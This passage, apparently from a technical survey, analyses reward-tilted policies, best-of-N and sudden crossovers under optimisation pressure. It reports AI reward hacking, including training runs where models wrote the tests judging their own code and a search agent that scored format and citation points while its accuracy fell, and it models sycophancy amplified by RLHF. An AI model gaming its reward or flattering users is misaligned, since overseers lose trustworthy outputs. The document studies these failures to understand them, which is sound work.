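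For independent draws, $I$ is a Legendre transform and therefore always convex, so the Gibbs conditioning principle needed no separate condition on its shape. $I$ can have dents only when the draws are dependent. In physics, dents come from long-range interactions, in which every particle affects every other. A language model could produce one if a prompt leads to two distinct modes of response. A reward that judges the whole response can also link its distant parts, but whether real reward models create dents is an empirical question.

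Averages inside a dent can be reached with a different exponent. In a later paper on asymptotic equivalence, Touchette describes generalised canonical ensembles, which replace $\beta R_n$ with $n\,h(R_n/n)$ for some nonlinear function $h$. A suitable $h$ adds a penalty on the squared distance between the average reward and its target, strong enough to outweigh the dent. A training run could do the same by rewarding closeness to a target score, whereas raising $\beta$ would make the average reward jump past the target.

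Even full equivalence covers only typical behaviour. In the same paper, Touchette stresses that two equivalent laws can have different rate functions for the same quantity, as long as those functions have the same zeros. So a kind of failure that becomes exponentially rare under both laws may still be far more common under one of them.

### Best-of-N on long outputs

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N and the tilt become equivalent as outputs get longer. They assume that the base model draws $m$ tokens independently from one distribution $p$ over a finite vocabulary, and that the reward is a sum of token scores. The score of token $i$ is $\log q_i$, where $q$ is another distribution over the same vocabulary. They also assume that every token has a probability above some fixed floor, and that no two tokens have the same probability under $p$ or the same score.

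Under these assumptions the tilted policy also draws its tokens independently, with probabilities proportional to $p_iq_i^\beta$. If each token contributes $\delta$ nats of divergence, the whole output has divergence $m\delta$. The divergence of best-of-N is at most $\log N$, so the matching number of candidates is $N=e^{m\delta}$.

Best-of-N makes independent tokens dependent. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token outputs, two candidates and a vocabulary of three. The highest-scoring token appears in a given position with probability 0.334 and in both with probability 0.078, compared with 0.112 under independence. Once an output has that token in one position, it can be selected without having it in the other.

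The proof of equivalence has three main steps:

1. By Sanov's theorem, a base-model output has token frequencies close to $r$ with probability about $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(r\|p)}$. Among $e^{m\delta}$ candidates, frequencies with a divergence below $\delta$ almost surely appear, and those with a divergence above $\delta$ almost surely do not. The winner has the highest-scoring frequencies within the budget, which are those of the tilted policy.
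2. The reward per token depends only on these frequencies, so the two methods have the same mean reward per token in the limit.
3. The total reward of best-of-N therefore falls short of the optimum by an amount that grows more slowly than $m$. By the bound on near-optimal policies given earlier, so does its divergence from the tilted policy.

The conclusion is that

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=0,\qquad N=e^{m\delta}.$$

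Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to tokens that form a Markov chain.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three tokens, $p=(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ and $q=(\frac23,\frac19,\frac29)$. With $\delta=0.11$ and $m=10$, the matching $N$ is $e^{1.1}\approx3$. They plot the average token frequencies of best-of-3 and call them remarkably close to the tilted policy.

The numerical agreement is weaker. The tilt has $\beta\approx0.71$ and frequencies of about $(0.39,0.16,0.45)$, while the calculated frequencies for best-of-3 are roughly $(0.30,0.21,0.49)$, about halfway between the tilt's and the base model's. Best-of-3 achieves only a little over half of the tilt's gain in reward. It could not do much better, because its divergence is at most $\ln3-\frac23\approx0.43$ nats, well below the budget of 1.1. The unused part of the budget never exceeds about one nat, so it matters less for longer outputs.

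But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with output length. At the same $\delta$, a 500-token output would need $e^{55}$ candidates, or about $10^{24}$.

### Does the total divergence vanish?

The introduction to Yang and colleagues' paper describes the divergence between the two policies as vanishingly small, but the theorem divides it by $m$. To see how much this matters, suppose token scores are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\delta=0.5$, so the tilt has $\beta=1$ and a mean score of 1 per token.

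| $m$ | $\log N$ | Total KL of best-of-N from the tilt (nats) | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.01 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.14 | 0.0016 |

For long outputs the total is close to $\frac12\log(4\pi m\delta)-1.58$, which grows without limit. The total reward of a tilted output has standard deviation $\sqrt m$, or about 45 at $m=2{,}000$. Under best-of-N the standard deviation stays near 1.3 at any length, because the maximum reward among so many candidates barely varies. One could therefore tell which method produced a sufficiently long output from its total reward, with little chance of error, even though the two methods' token frequencies would look the same. The effect also occurs with a finite vocabulary, where the spread of the tilted reward still grows like $\sqrt m$ and the winning reward stays in a narrow range.

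Yang and colleagues also conjecture that unusual rewards under best-of-N have the same rate function as under the tilt. The union bound is enough to refute this. Let $s$ be the typical reward per token, so $I(s)=\delta$, and take $t>s$. The chance that any of $e^{m\delta}$ candidates reaches an average of $t$ is at most about $e^{-m[I(t)-\delta]}$. Under the tilt, the corresponding exponent is

$$I(t)-\delta-\beta(t-s),$$

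which is smaller, so the tilt overshoots far more often. In the Gaussian example with 20 tokens, a tilted output averages at least 1.5 per token with probability 1.3%. For best-of-N the probability is about 2 in 10 million.

If reward-model errors occur mainly at scores well above the typical optimised score, the tilted policy will produce outputs with these errors much more often than best-of-N, even though both methods have the same reward per token in the limit.

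## Can a small increase in optimisation cause a sudden change in outputs?

A small increase in optimisation can cause a sudden change in outputs if the base model has a rare kind of output whose reward is far above the rest. As the tilt strength $\beta$ rises, such outputs can stay negligible at first and then come to make up most of the samples within a narrow range of $\beta$. In a finite model the change is always continuous, but it can be steep.

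Physicists call such a change a phase transition only in the limit of a large system. Let $\Lambda_\ell$ be the cumulant generating function of the total reward for a system of size $\ell$, such as an output $\ell$ units long. As $\ell$ grows, $\Lambda_\ell(\beta)/\ell$ approaches the limit $\lambda(\beta)$ introduced earlier, whose slope is the tilted policy's average reward per unit of size. A phase transition is a value of $\beta$ at which $\lambda$ is not analytic, meaning that no single power series describes it on both sides. An abrupt transition is a kink in $\lambda$, where the slope, and therefore the average reward per unit of size, jumps.

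A finite model cannot have a phase transition. Its normaliser $Z_\beta$ is a finite sum of terms $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta U(y)}$, so $\Lambda=\log Z_\beta$ is analytic at every $\beta$. Mean reward rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of reward under the tilted policy, which is at most a quarter of the squared range of rewards. A steep crossover therefore requires the tilted policy to be split between outputs with very different rewards.

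Machine-learning papers often use the term "phase transition" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, applies it to any qualitative shift in behaviour, sudden or not. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues look for rapid changes as they vary the sampling temperature, which sets how random each next token is. For a small model continuing one prompt, they found that the text changed from frozen to coherent near a temperature of 0.02, and from coherent to disordered near 0.5. But sampling temperature acts on each token separately and does not tilt whole outputs. Raising it sometimes made the text more probable on average under the original model, which could not happen if whole outputs were tilted by their log-probability.

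### A rare exploit

Suppose the base model's ordinary outputs have normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and variance 1. With probability $e^{-20}$, about one in 485 million, the model instead produces an exploit, an output that fools the reward model. The rewards of exploits are also normally distributed, with mean 5 and variance 1.

Tilting a normal distribution of variance 1 raises its mean by $\beta$ and leaves the variance unchanged. The normaliser is

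$$Z_\beta=(1-e^{-20})\,e^{\beta^2/2}+e^{-20}\,e^{5\beta+\beta^2/2},$$

so the odds of an exploit under the tilted policy are almost exactly $e^{5\beta-20}$. They reach 1 at $\beta=4$, and the share of exploits is

$$w(\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(\beta-4)}}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that the reward model scores ordinary outputs correctly and that exploits are worthless.

| β | Share of exploits | Mean U | KL from base (nats) | Mean V |
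|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005% | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.03 | 4.6 | 2.98 |
| 3.5 | 7.6% | 3.88 | 7.4 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.50 | 17.3 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 | 92% | 9.12 | 28.3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9.97 | 32.3 | 0.03 |

At $\beta=4$, the policy is an even mixture of ordinary outputs, with a mean reward of 4, and exploits, with a mean reward of 9. Few outputs score near the overall mean of 6.5. A policy that produced only the tilted ordinary outputs would have a KL divergence of $4^2/2=8$ nats, and one that produced only the tilted exploits would have $8+20=28$ nats. The mixture has a KL divergence of 17.3 nats, the average of these two values minus $\ln2$.

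The behaviour at $\beta=2$ gives little warning of the crossover. Only one output in 22,000 is an exploit, and proxy reward and true value both rise as intended. The same crossover would be welcome if the rare outputs were excellent solutions instead of exploits.

The crossover occurs when $\beta$ times the reward gap equals minus the logarithm of the exploit's base probability. Here that means $5\beta=20$, so $\beta=4$. The same rule applies to the earlier example of a reward model that scores one bad output in a thousand too highly. The gap there is 1, so the crossover is at $\beta=\ln 1000\approx6.9$.

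The share of exploits grows from 10% to 90% as $5(\beta-4)$ goes from $-\ln9$ to $\ln9$, so the crossover has a width of $2\ln9/5\approx0.88$. This is $2\ln9/20$, or 22%, of the midpoint $\beta=4$. If rewards have the same spread in both groups, this relative width depends only on the exploit's base probability. For a base probability of one in a thousand, it is 64%.

### Longer outputs

To turn the crossover into a phase transition, let both the rewards and the log-probabilities grow with length. For an output $\ell$ times as long, let the total reward of ordinary outputs be normal with mean 0 and variance $\ell$. Exploits have base probability $e^{-20\ell}$ and rewards with mean $5\ell$ and variance $\ell$. Then

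$$\frac1\ell\Lambda_\ell(\beta)\approx\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\frac1\ell\log\!\left(1+e^{5\ell(\beta-4)}\right)\longrightarrow\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\max\{0,\,5(\beta-4)\}.$$

The limit has a kink at $\beta=4$, where its slope jumps from 4 to 9. For finite $\ell$, the slope changes over a range of $\beta$ of width $0.88/\ell$, so the change becomes more sudden as outputs get longer.

This assumes that the exploit must span the whole output, so that each extra stretch of text makes it rarer and more rewarding. If the exploit is a single flattering phrase that earns a fixed bonus, its base probability and reward gap can stay the same as the output gets longer, and then the crossover does not sharpen. A reward model that gives one score to the whole response may also have a fixed reward gap while a long exploit keeps getting rarer. Then the crossover moves to $\beta=4\ell$ and keeps its width of 0.88,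 so it narrows only relative to $\beta$.

### The dent between the modes

The rate function of the reward per unit length takes the cheaper of the two ways to reach an average $u$:

$$I(u)=\min\left\{\frac{u^2}{2},\;20+\frac{(u-5)^2}{2}\right\}.$$

The graph of the rate function follows the lower of two parabolas, which cross at $u=6.5$. A line of slope 4 touches the ordinary branch at $u=4$ and the exploit branch at $u=9$, and the rate function lies above the line between those points.

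| Average reward $u$ | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate function $I(u)$ | 2 | 8 | 12.5 | 21.125 | 24.5 | 28 | 32.5 |
| Common tangent | 0 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Height above the tangent | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The slope of the tangent is the tilt strength at the transition. Averages between 4 and 9 do not meet the convexity condition for conditioning and tilting to agree, so no tilt makes them typical.

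A KL budget inside the gap produces a mixture of the two modes. For long outputs with a budget of $\delta$ nats per unit length, where $\delta$ is between 8 and 28, the tilt strength is close to 4 and the share of exploits is close to $(\delta-8)/20$. At the original length, a budget of 12 nats gives $\beta\approx3.8$ and 27% exploits, and budgets from 10 to 25 nats correspond to tilt strengths between about 3.7 and 4.3. A developer who raises the KL budget in small steps therefore sees exploits increase gradually, by four to five percentage points per nat, while a developer who adjusts $\beta$ sees the same change as sudden.

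Hard conditioning can reach the averages that tilting skips. If we keep only long outputs whose average reward is at least 6, the typical average is just above 6. Nearly all of these outputs are ordinary, because at 6, $I$ is 18 on the ordinary branch and 20.5 on the exploit branch. If the threshold is above 6.5, $I$ is lower on the exploit branch, so conditioning also selects exploits.

Hard conditioning and tilting give very different results even at the original length. When base-model outputs are conditioned on a reward of at least 6, the mean reward is 6.25 and 25% of the outputs are exploits. The tilt with the same mean reward has 46% exploits. Its KL divergence is lower (16.3 nats compared with 20.5), but so is its mean true value (2.2 compared with 4.6). Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 increases the share of exploits under hard conditioning to 97%, so hard conditioning also has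 a steep crossover.

Best-of-N is even safer in this example. With a million candidates, its KL divergence is 12.8 nats, and the chance that at least one candidate is an exploit is 0.2%. At the same KL divergence, 30% of the tilted distribution's outputs are exploits. The tilted distribution has a mean proxy reward of 5.4 and a mean true value of 2.7, while both means are about 4.9 for best-of-N.

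### Freezing onto a few outputs

Strong tilting can also concentrate a policy on a handful of outputs even when there is no separate high-reward mode. The standard model for this is the random energy model, which gives each of a huge number of configurations an independent random energy. The physicist Bernard Derrida proposed it in the early 1980s, according to the lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010).

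In terms of reward, take $K$ equally likely outputs and draw their rewards independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. About $Ke^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ outputs have a reward of at least $r$, to leading exponential order. This number falls to one near

$$r_{\max}=\sigma\sqrt{2\log K},$$

so there are almost no outputs above that level. The tilted policy concentrates around a reward of $\beta\sigma^2$ for as long as outputs exist there. It runs out of them at

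$$\beta_c=\frac{\sqrt{2\log K}}{\sigma}.$$

Below $\beta_c$, the KL divergence is about $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, and the policy spreads over roughly $Ke^{-\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$ outputs. At $\beta_c$, the divergence reaches $\log K$, close to its maximum, and the policy freezes. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) describes the same transition as a condensation from an exponential number of configurations onto a much smaller number.

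For a million outputs with $\sigma=1$, $\beta_c$ is about 5.3. The policy spreads over roughly 135,000 outputs at $\beta=2$, 11,000 at $\beta=3$ and a few hundred at $\beta=4$. Beyond $\beta_c$, only a few outputs have appreciable probability. The chance that two samples are the same output, averaged over the random rewards, is then $1-\beta_c/\beta$ in the limit of large $K$, which is one half at $\beta=2\beta_c$.

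The transition is less abrupt than a jump between modes. If $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $\log K$, then $\beta_c$ stays fixed and $\Lambda / \log K$ has a limit. The limit's slope, which gives the mean reward, is continuous at $\beta_c$, but the limit's curvature jumps from a positive value to zero. The distribution need not be normal, since *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) treats the model for any strictly convex rate function.

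The limit is a rough guide at ordinary sizes because it requires $\log K$ to be large. The expected maximum of a million normal rewards is 4.86, while the formula for $r_{\max}$ gives 5.26. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, finds the same slow convergence in randomly generated grammars, which also have a freezing transition.

Real outputs are not equally likely, and similar outputs tend to have similar rewards, so $\beta_c$ is not a prediction for a particular language model. But the simplified model shows how freezing changes the effect of reward-model error. Before freezing, the policy's true value is an average over many outputs, so one badly scored response has little effect. After freezing, a single response with a large positive error can determine what the policy produces for a given prompt.

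### When stronger optimisation reverses direction

The share of a behaviour can also rise and then fall as $\beta$ increases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, let $p_1$ be the base probability of an agreeing response and $p_0$ that of a correcting one. Let $m_1(\beta)$ and $m_0(\beta)$ be the base-model averages of $e^{\beta U}$ within the two groups. They show that tilting changes the probability of agreement by exactly

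$$\frac{p_1p_0\,[m_1(\beta)-m_0(\beta)]}{Z_\beta}.$$

Tilting therefore amplifies sycophancy if and only if $m_1(\beta)>m_0(\beta)$. At small $\beta$, this holds when agreeing responses have the higher mean reward. As $\beta$ grows, the highest rewards in each group dominate the averages, so the sign of $m_1(\beta)-m_0(\beta)$ can change.

In their counterexample, every agreeing response has reward 1. A correcting response has reward $R>1$ with small probability $\eta$ and reward 0 otherwise. If $\eta R<1$, agreement has the higher mean reward, so weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic, but strong optimisation makes it less sycophantic because the rare corrections with reward $R$ eventually outweigh all other responses.

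With $\eta=0.01$, $R=3$ and a base model that agrees half the time, the rate of agreement rises to about 71% near $\beta=1.3$, returns to 50% at $\beta\approx2.25$ and falls to 20% at $\beta=3$. The reversal helps here because the rare high-reward responses are honest. If they were sycophantic, weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy and strong optimisation would increase it again.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents amplification, $\max\{0,\frac1\beta\log(m_1/m_0)\}$. In the numerical example it is 0.83 at $\beta=1$, 0.19 at $\beta=2$ and zero from $\beta=2.25$ onwards, so a penalty set for one value of $\beta$ can be too small or larger than needed at another.

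Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the others. This supports the mean-reward condition over the range they tested, but it is not evidence of a reversal in real reward models.

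The amplification condition gives the direction of a change, not its size. In the two-mode example, tilting amplifies exploits at every positive $\beta$, but their share at $\beta=1$ is only about 3 in 10 million.

### Abrupt reward hacking during training

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task, has appeared suddenly in training runs. This doesn't by itself show that the ideal tilted policy has a steep crossover, because that policy depends only on the base model, the reward and $\beta$, while a training run also depends on which outputs are sampled and how the model is updated on them.

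*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provided early evidence of sudden changes. In four of nine pairs of environment and flawed reward, it found thresholds at which proxy reward rose rapidly and true reward fell. The experiments mainly varied model size, which changes the policies an agent can learn, so these thresholds are not crossovers in $\beta$.

The most direct recent evidence points to training dynamics. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the model write the test function that judged its own code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks. Among runs that started from the same model, onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem, and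 also between repeated runs of the same recipe. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always bring an earlier onset. Problem orders that they chose with a simulator of training delayed onset by 97% on average.

None of these settings appears in the formula for the tilted policy. The reward in these experiments also gave a successful hack the same score as a correct solution that compiled, and an ideal tilt doesn't change the odds between two outputs with the same reward. If the base model solved a problem 10% of the time and successfully hacked it 0.1% of the time, no tilt could make successful hacks more than about 1% of outputs. Tilting could still make hacks dominant on problems that the base model almost never solves, so equilibrium may explain part of where training ends up, but it does not explain why onset depends on the learning rate.

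A crossover in the ideal policy may also fail to appear in training if exploits are too rare to be sampled. At $\beta=4$ in the two-mode example, half of the tilted policy's outputs are exploits. Yet 19.3 million samples from the base model, the total number of outputs Deng and colleagues collected, would contain only 0.04 exploits on average. Training cannot directly reinforce an exploit until one is sampled, although reinforcing similar outputs may make it more likely. Once sampled, an exploit can quickly become common. Deng and colleagues give this explanation for why exploits emerged earlier when they drew more samples per problem.

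A drop in proxy reward is another sign that training dynamics caused a change, since the ideal policy's mean proxy reward never falls as $\beta$ rises. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model's responses grew very long near step 24,000 and its reward fell sharply, which a path of increasing tilts could not have produced. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, with no reasoning, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

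Other abrupt changes are harder to classify. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that models training on programming problems first attempted hacks that failed, then returned to legitimate solutions after about 10 steps, and began hacking successfully after about 25. The pattern recurred across five random seeds for each of two models. Increasing the tilt could produce the same sequence if failed hacks scored lowest and successful hacks highest. But the paper suggests that the models got better at hacking by practising legitimate solutions, which would be an effect of learning.

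*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward was about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format, so the agent could score well without answering correctly. The paper places the break at step 1,302, but its table shows the fall in accuracy at step 1,000. Doubling the maximum output length did not help. A single run cannot show whether the ideal policy has a steep crossover.

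Loss of variety during training isn't necessarily freezing either. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal tilt approaches the base model restricted to passing outputs, which may be very diverse. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simple policies in which each token depends only on the previous one lost nearly all their variety as their pass rate approached 1. This happened for all eight random base models because the policy family was too restricted to contain the ideal policy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that without a KL penalty, idealised gradient training collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start, whereas an ideal tilt would preserve the relative probabilities of all valid strategies.

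## How does tilting work when text is generated token by token?

The reward-tilted policy assigns probabilities to complete outputs, but a language model chooses one token at a time. A sampler can still follow the tilted policy exactly if it multiplies each next-token probability by a factor that depends on how the rest of the output is likely to score. In practice, developers have to estimate this factor, and small errors can build up over a long output.

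### The next-token rule

Write $y_{\le t}$ for a prefix, the first $t$ tokens of an output, and define

$$h(y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta U}\mid y_{\le t}\right],$$

the average of $e^{\beta U}$ over the base model's completions of that prefix. For the empty prefix, $h$ is the normaliser $Z_\beta$. For a complete output, it is $e^{\beta U}$.

Adding up the tilted probabilities of all outputs that begin with $y_{\le t}$ gives $\pi_\beta(y_{\le t})=\pi_0(y_{\le t})\,h(y_{\le t})/Z_\beta$. Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives

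$$\pi_\beta(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{h(y_{\le t})}{h(y_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the base model's average of $h$ over the possible next tokens, so the new probabilities sum to one. When we multiply these probabilities along a whole output, every intermediate value of $h$ cancels, leaving the base model's probability of that output times $e^{\beta U}/Z_\beta$.

This token-by-token rule is the Doob h-transform. Chetrite and Touchette (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations*, trace it to Joseph Doob's work on Brownian motion conditioned to leave an interval at a chosen end. The rule also applies when text isn't generated from left to right. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *D-DOIT*, prove it for masked diffusion models, which start from a blank sequence and fill in tokens over several steps. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*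 (2025) applies it to steps of reasoning instead of tokens, where $h$ scores an unfinished chain of reasoning.

Hard conditioning follows the same rule if we replace $e^{\beta U}$ with 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest. Then $h$ is the probability that the base model completes the prefix acceptably. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses this version for text that must obey a formal grammar, and contrasts it with masking. Masking is a common shortcut that only removes tokens the grammar forbids at the current position. Suppose two opening tokens are equally likely, and the base model completes the first grammatically 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Under conditioning, the first token has probability 0.9. Under masking, its probability stays at 0.5, because either token could still lead to a valid text.

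### Soft values

The logarithm of $h$, divided by $\beta$, is the soft value function of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note. Call it $W$, to keep it apart from the true value $V$. It equals $U$ on a complete output, and averaging $h$ over the next token gives a backward recursion for every shorter prefix:

$$W(y_{<t})=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{y_t}\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,e^{\beta W(y_{\le t})}.$$

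By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, $W$ is the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can achieve on the rest of the output. For small $\beta$, $W$ is close to the mean reward of the base model's completions, and for large $\beta$ it approaches the reward of the best possible completion.

A prefix can therefore have a high soft value even if nearly all of its completions score badly. Suppose every completion of opening A has reward 1, while completions of opening B have reward 0, except for one in a hundred that exploits an error in the reward model and gets 6. The mean reward after B is only 0.06, but at $\beta=1$, $h$ is 2.72 after A and $0.99+0.01e^6\approx5.02$ after B, so the soft values are 1 and 1.61. If the base model uses the openings equally often, the tilted policy chooses B 65% of the time and then completes it with the exploit four times out of five. An error that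 the reward model makes only at the end of a text thus changes the probability of the first token.

### Three binary tokens

Suppose the base model writes three independent tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the number of neighbouring pairs of 1s. With $\beta=\ln2.5\approx0.916$, each pair multiplies an output's weight by 2.5.

We find $h$ by working backwards. The outputs 111 and 110 have weights 6.25 and 2.5, so $h(11)$ is their average, 4.375. Similarly, $h(10)=1$, $h(01)=1.75$ and $h(00)=1$. Averaging again gives $h(1)=2.688$ and $h(0)=1.375$, and their average is $Z_\beta=2.031$. The first token is therefore 1 with probability $0.5\times2.688/2.031=0.662$, although that token earns no reward by itself. After a first 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.814, and after 11 the third is 1 with probability 0.714. The product of these three probabilities,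 0.385, is the tilted probability of 111.

A simpler method would tilt each token by its immediate reward. The first token then stays at 50:50, and any token that follows a 1 is 1 with probability $2.5/3.5=0.714$.

| Output | Reward | Base model | Exact tilt | Tilt by immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.255 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| 011 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.179 |
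| 101, 100, 010 (each) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| 001, 000 (each) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.125 |

The mean reward is 1.08 under the exact tilt and 0.79 under the simpler method. Changing $\beta$ can't make the simpler method's distribution match the exact tilt. The outputs 110 and 011 have the same base probability and the same reward, so every tilt of the base model makes them equally likely, but the simpler method doesn't. At each step it divides the next-token probabilities by 1.75 after a 1 and by 1 after a 0, so 110 is divided by 1.75 twice and 011 only once. In the exact rule, the values of $h$ cancel this effect.

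### Temperature sampling

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive a more general rule by the same backward recursion. They look for the sampling method with the best chance that at least one of $k$ outputs passes a checker, subject to a minimum average randomness per token and a limit on how implausible the outputs may be under the base model. For fixed limits the answer does not depend on $k$. The optimal law for whole outputs is

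$$q(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1/T}\,e^{\kappa U(y)},$$

where $U$ is the checker's verdict and the two constraints determine the temperature $T$ and the weight $\kappa$. At $T=1$ this is the reward-tilted policy with tilt strength $\kappa$, and the token-level rule is the h-transform.

Without a checker, the optimum raises the probability of the whole output to the power $1/T$ and rescales. Ordinary temperature sampling does this to each next-token probability, which amounts to tilting by an immediate reward equal to the token's log-probability. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model opens with A 60% of the time, followed by one of 100 equally likely continuations, and with B 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. At $T=0.5$, temperature sampling chooses A with probability 0.69, but the law for whole outputs gives A only 0.02, because each text that begins with A has a base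 probability of 0.006. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the two laws coincide when the correction for the remaining text is the same for every candidate token.

The practical decoder scores short continuations at uncertain tokens and chooses among several temperatures and checker weights. It had the best pass rate in 16 of 18 settings on two programming benchmarks. This is evidence that looking ahead helps, but it doesn't directly test the exact rule because the decoder only approximates it.

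### Long outputs with short memory

Large-deviation theory can say more about $h$ when the base model is a Markov chain and the reward is a sum over neighbouring states. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability of moving from state $a$ to state $b$, and let $r(a,b)$ be the reward for that move. The tilted transition matrix is

$$G_\beta(a,b)=P(a,b)\,e^{\beta r(a,b)}.$$

Its rows generally don't sum to one, so it is not itself a set of transition probabilities. Multiplying by $G_\beta$ once adds one more move to the exponential average, so an output with $m$ moves has

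$$Z_\beta=\sum_{a,b}\pi_0(a)\,(G_\beta^m)(a,b),$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability of starting in state $a$.

Suppose the number of states is finite, every state can reach every other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then gives $G_\beta$ a single largest eigenvalue $\rho(\beta)$, with a right eigenvector $v$ whose entries are all positive. A high power of a matrix grows like the power of its largest eigenvalue, so

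$$\lambda(\beta)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\log Z_\beta=\log\rho(\beta).$$

The leading eigenvalue thus replaces the one-draw normaliser of Cramér's theorem. It varies smoothly with $\beta$, so a chain of this kind cannot have a phase transition, and the rate function of its average reward is convex. This conclusion doesn't apply to the two-mode exploit in the previous section because that exploit had to span the whole output, and once the text becomes ordinary, it can't return to the exploit.

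Far from the end of a long output, $h$ is proportional to $v$, apart from a factor for the reward already earned. The h-transform then settles on fixed transition probabilities,

$$p(a,b)=\frac{G_\beta(a,b)\,v(b)}{\rho(\beta)\,v(a)}.$$

For the binary tokens, $\rho=1.5$ and $v$ is twice as large for 1 as for 0. The limiting probability of a 1 is therefore $5/6$ after a 1 and $2/3$ after a 0. These are the transition probabilities found earlier for a string of coin flips conditioned on at least two thirds of its neighbouring pairs being both heads.

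| Tokens left after this one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 after a 1 | 0.714 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Probability of a 1 after a 0 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.662 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

The gap to the limit shrinks sixfold with each further token, because the matrix's second eigenvalue is 0.25, one sixth of the first eigenvalue. The first token of a string completes no pair, so it behaves like a token that follows a 0. This explains the earlier exception, in which the first flip came up heads with probability $2/3$.

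### The driven process

Chetrite and Touchette call the chain with these fixed transitions the driven process. In *Nonequilibrium microcanonical and canonical ensembles and their equivalence* (2013), they compare it with two laws for a whole path: the original process conditioned on its average reward, and the original process tilted by its total reward. Both laws depend on when the path will end, whereas the driven process can run indefinitely. They show that all three are equivalent under the convexity condition given earlier for conditioning and tilting, and add that most earlier work assumed this equivalence.

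*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) derives the same matrix in a control setting, where it describes an agent's optimal behaviour over a long horizon.

The limit of large $\beta$ gives a chain conditioned never to break a rule. Suppose a string of fair coin flips must not contain two 1s in a row. The matrix of permitted moves has leading eigenvalue 0.809, so the probability that a long string obeys the rule falls by about 19% with each token. In the surviving strings, a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.382, and about 28% of tokens are 1s. Masking would leave that probability at 0.5 and raise the share of 1s to about 33%.

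The construction can fail when the reward depends only on where the path ends. In their longer paper, Chetrite and Touchette take a random process that always drifts back towards zero and condition it on a final position proportional to its duration. The conditioned process behaves normally for nearly all of that time, then climbs at the end. The driven process is the same as the original process, so it does not reproduce this climb. A language model with short memory would behave similarly if a reward model scored only its final answer. The exact h-transform would change the last few tokens, but the eigenvalue theory would predict no change.

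### Best-of-N with memory

Balasundaram and Rameshwar apply this theory to KL-budgeted training and best-of-N. Their state is a window of recent tokens, the base model starts in its long-run distribution, and the budget is $\delta$ nats per move. They write the tilted policy exactly as a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change with position,

$$p^{(t)}(a,b)=G_\beta(a,b)\,\frac{h^{(t)}(b)}{h^{(t-1)}(a)},\qquad h^{(m)}=1,\quad h^{(t-1)}=G_\beta h^{(t)},$$

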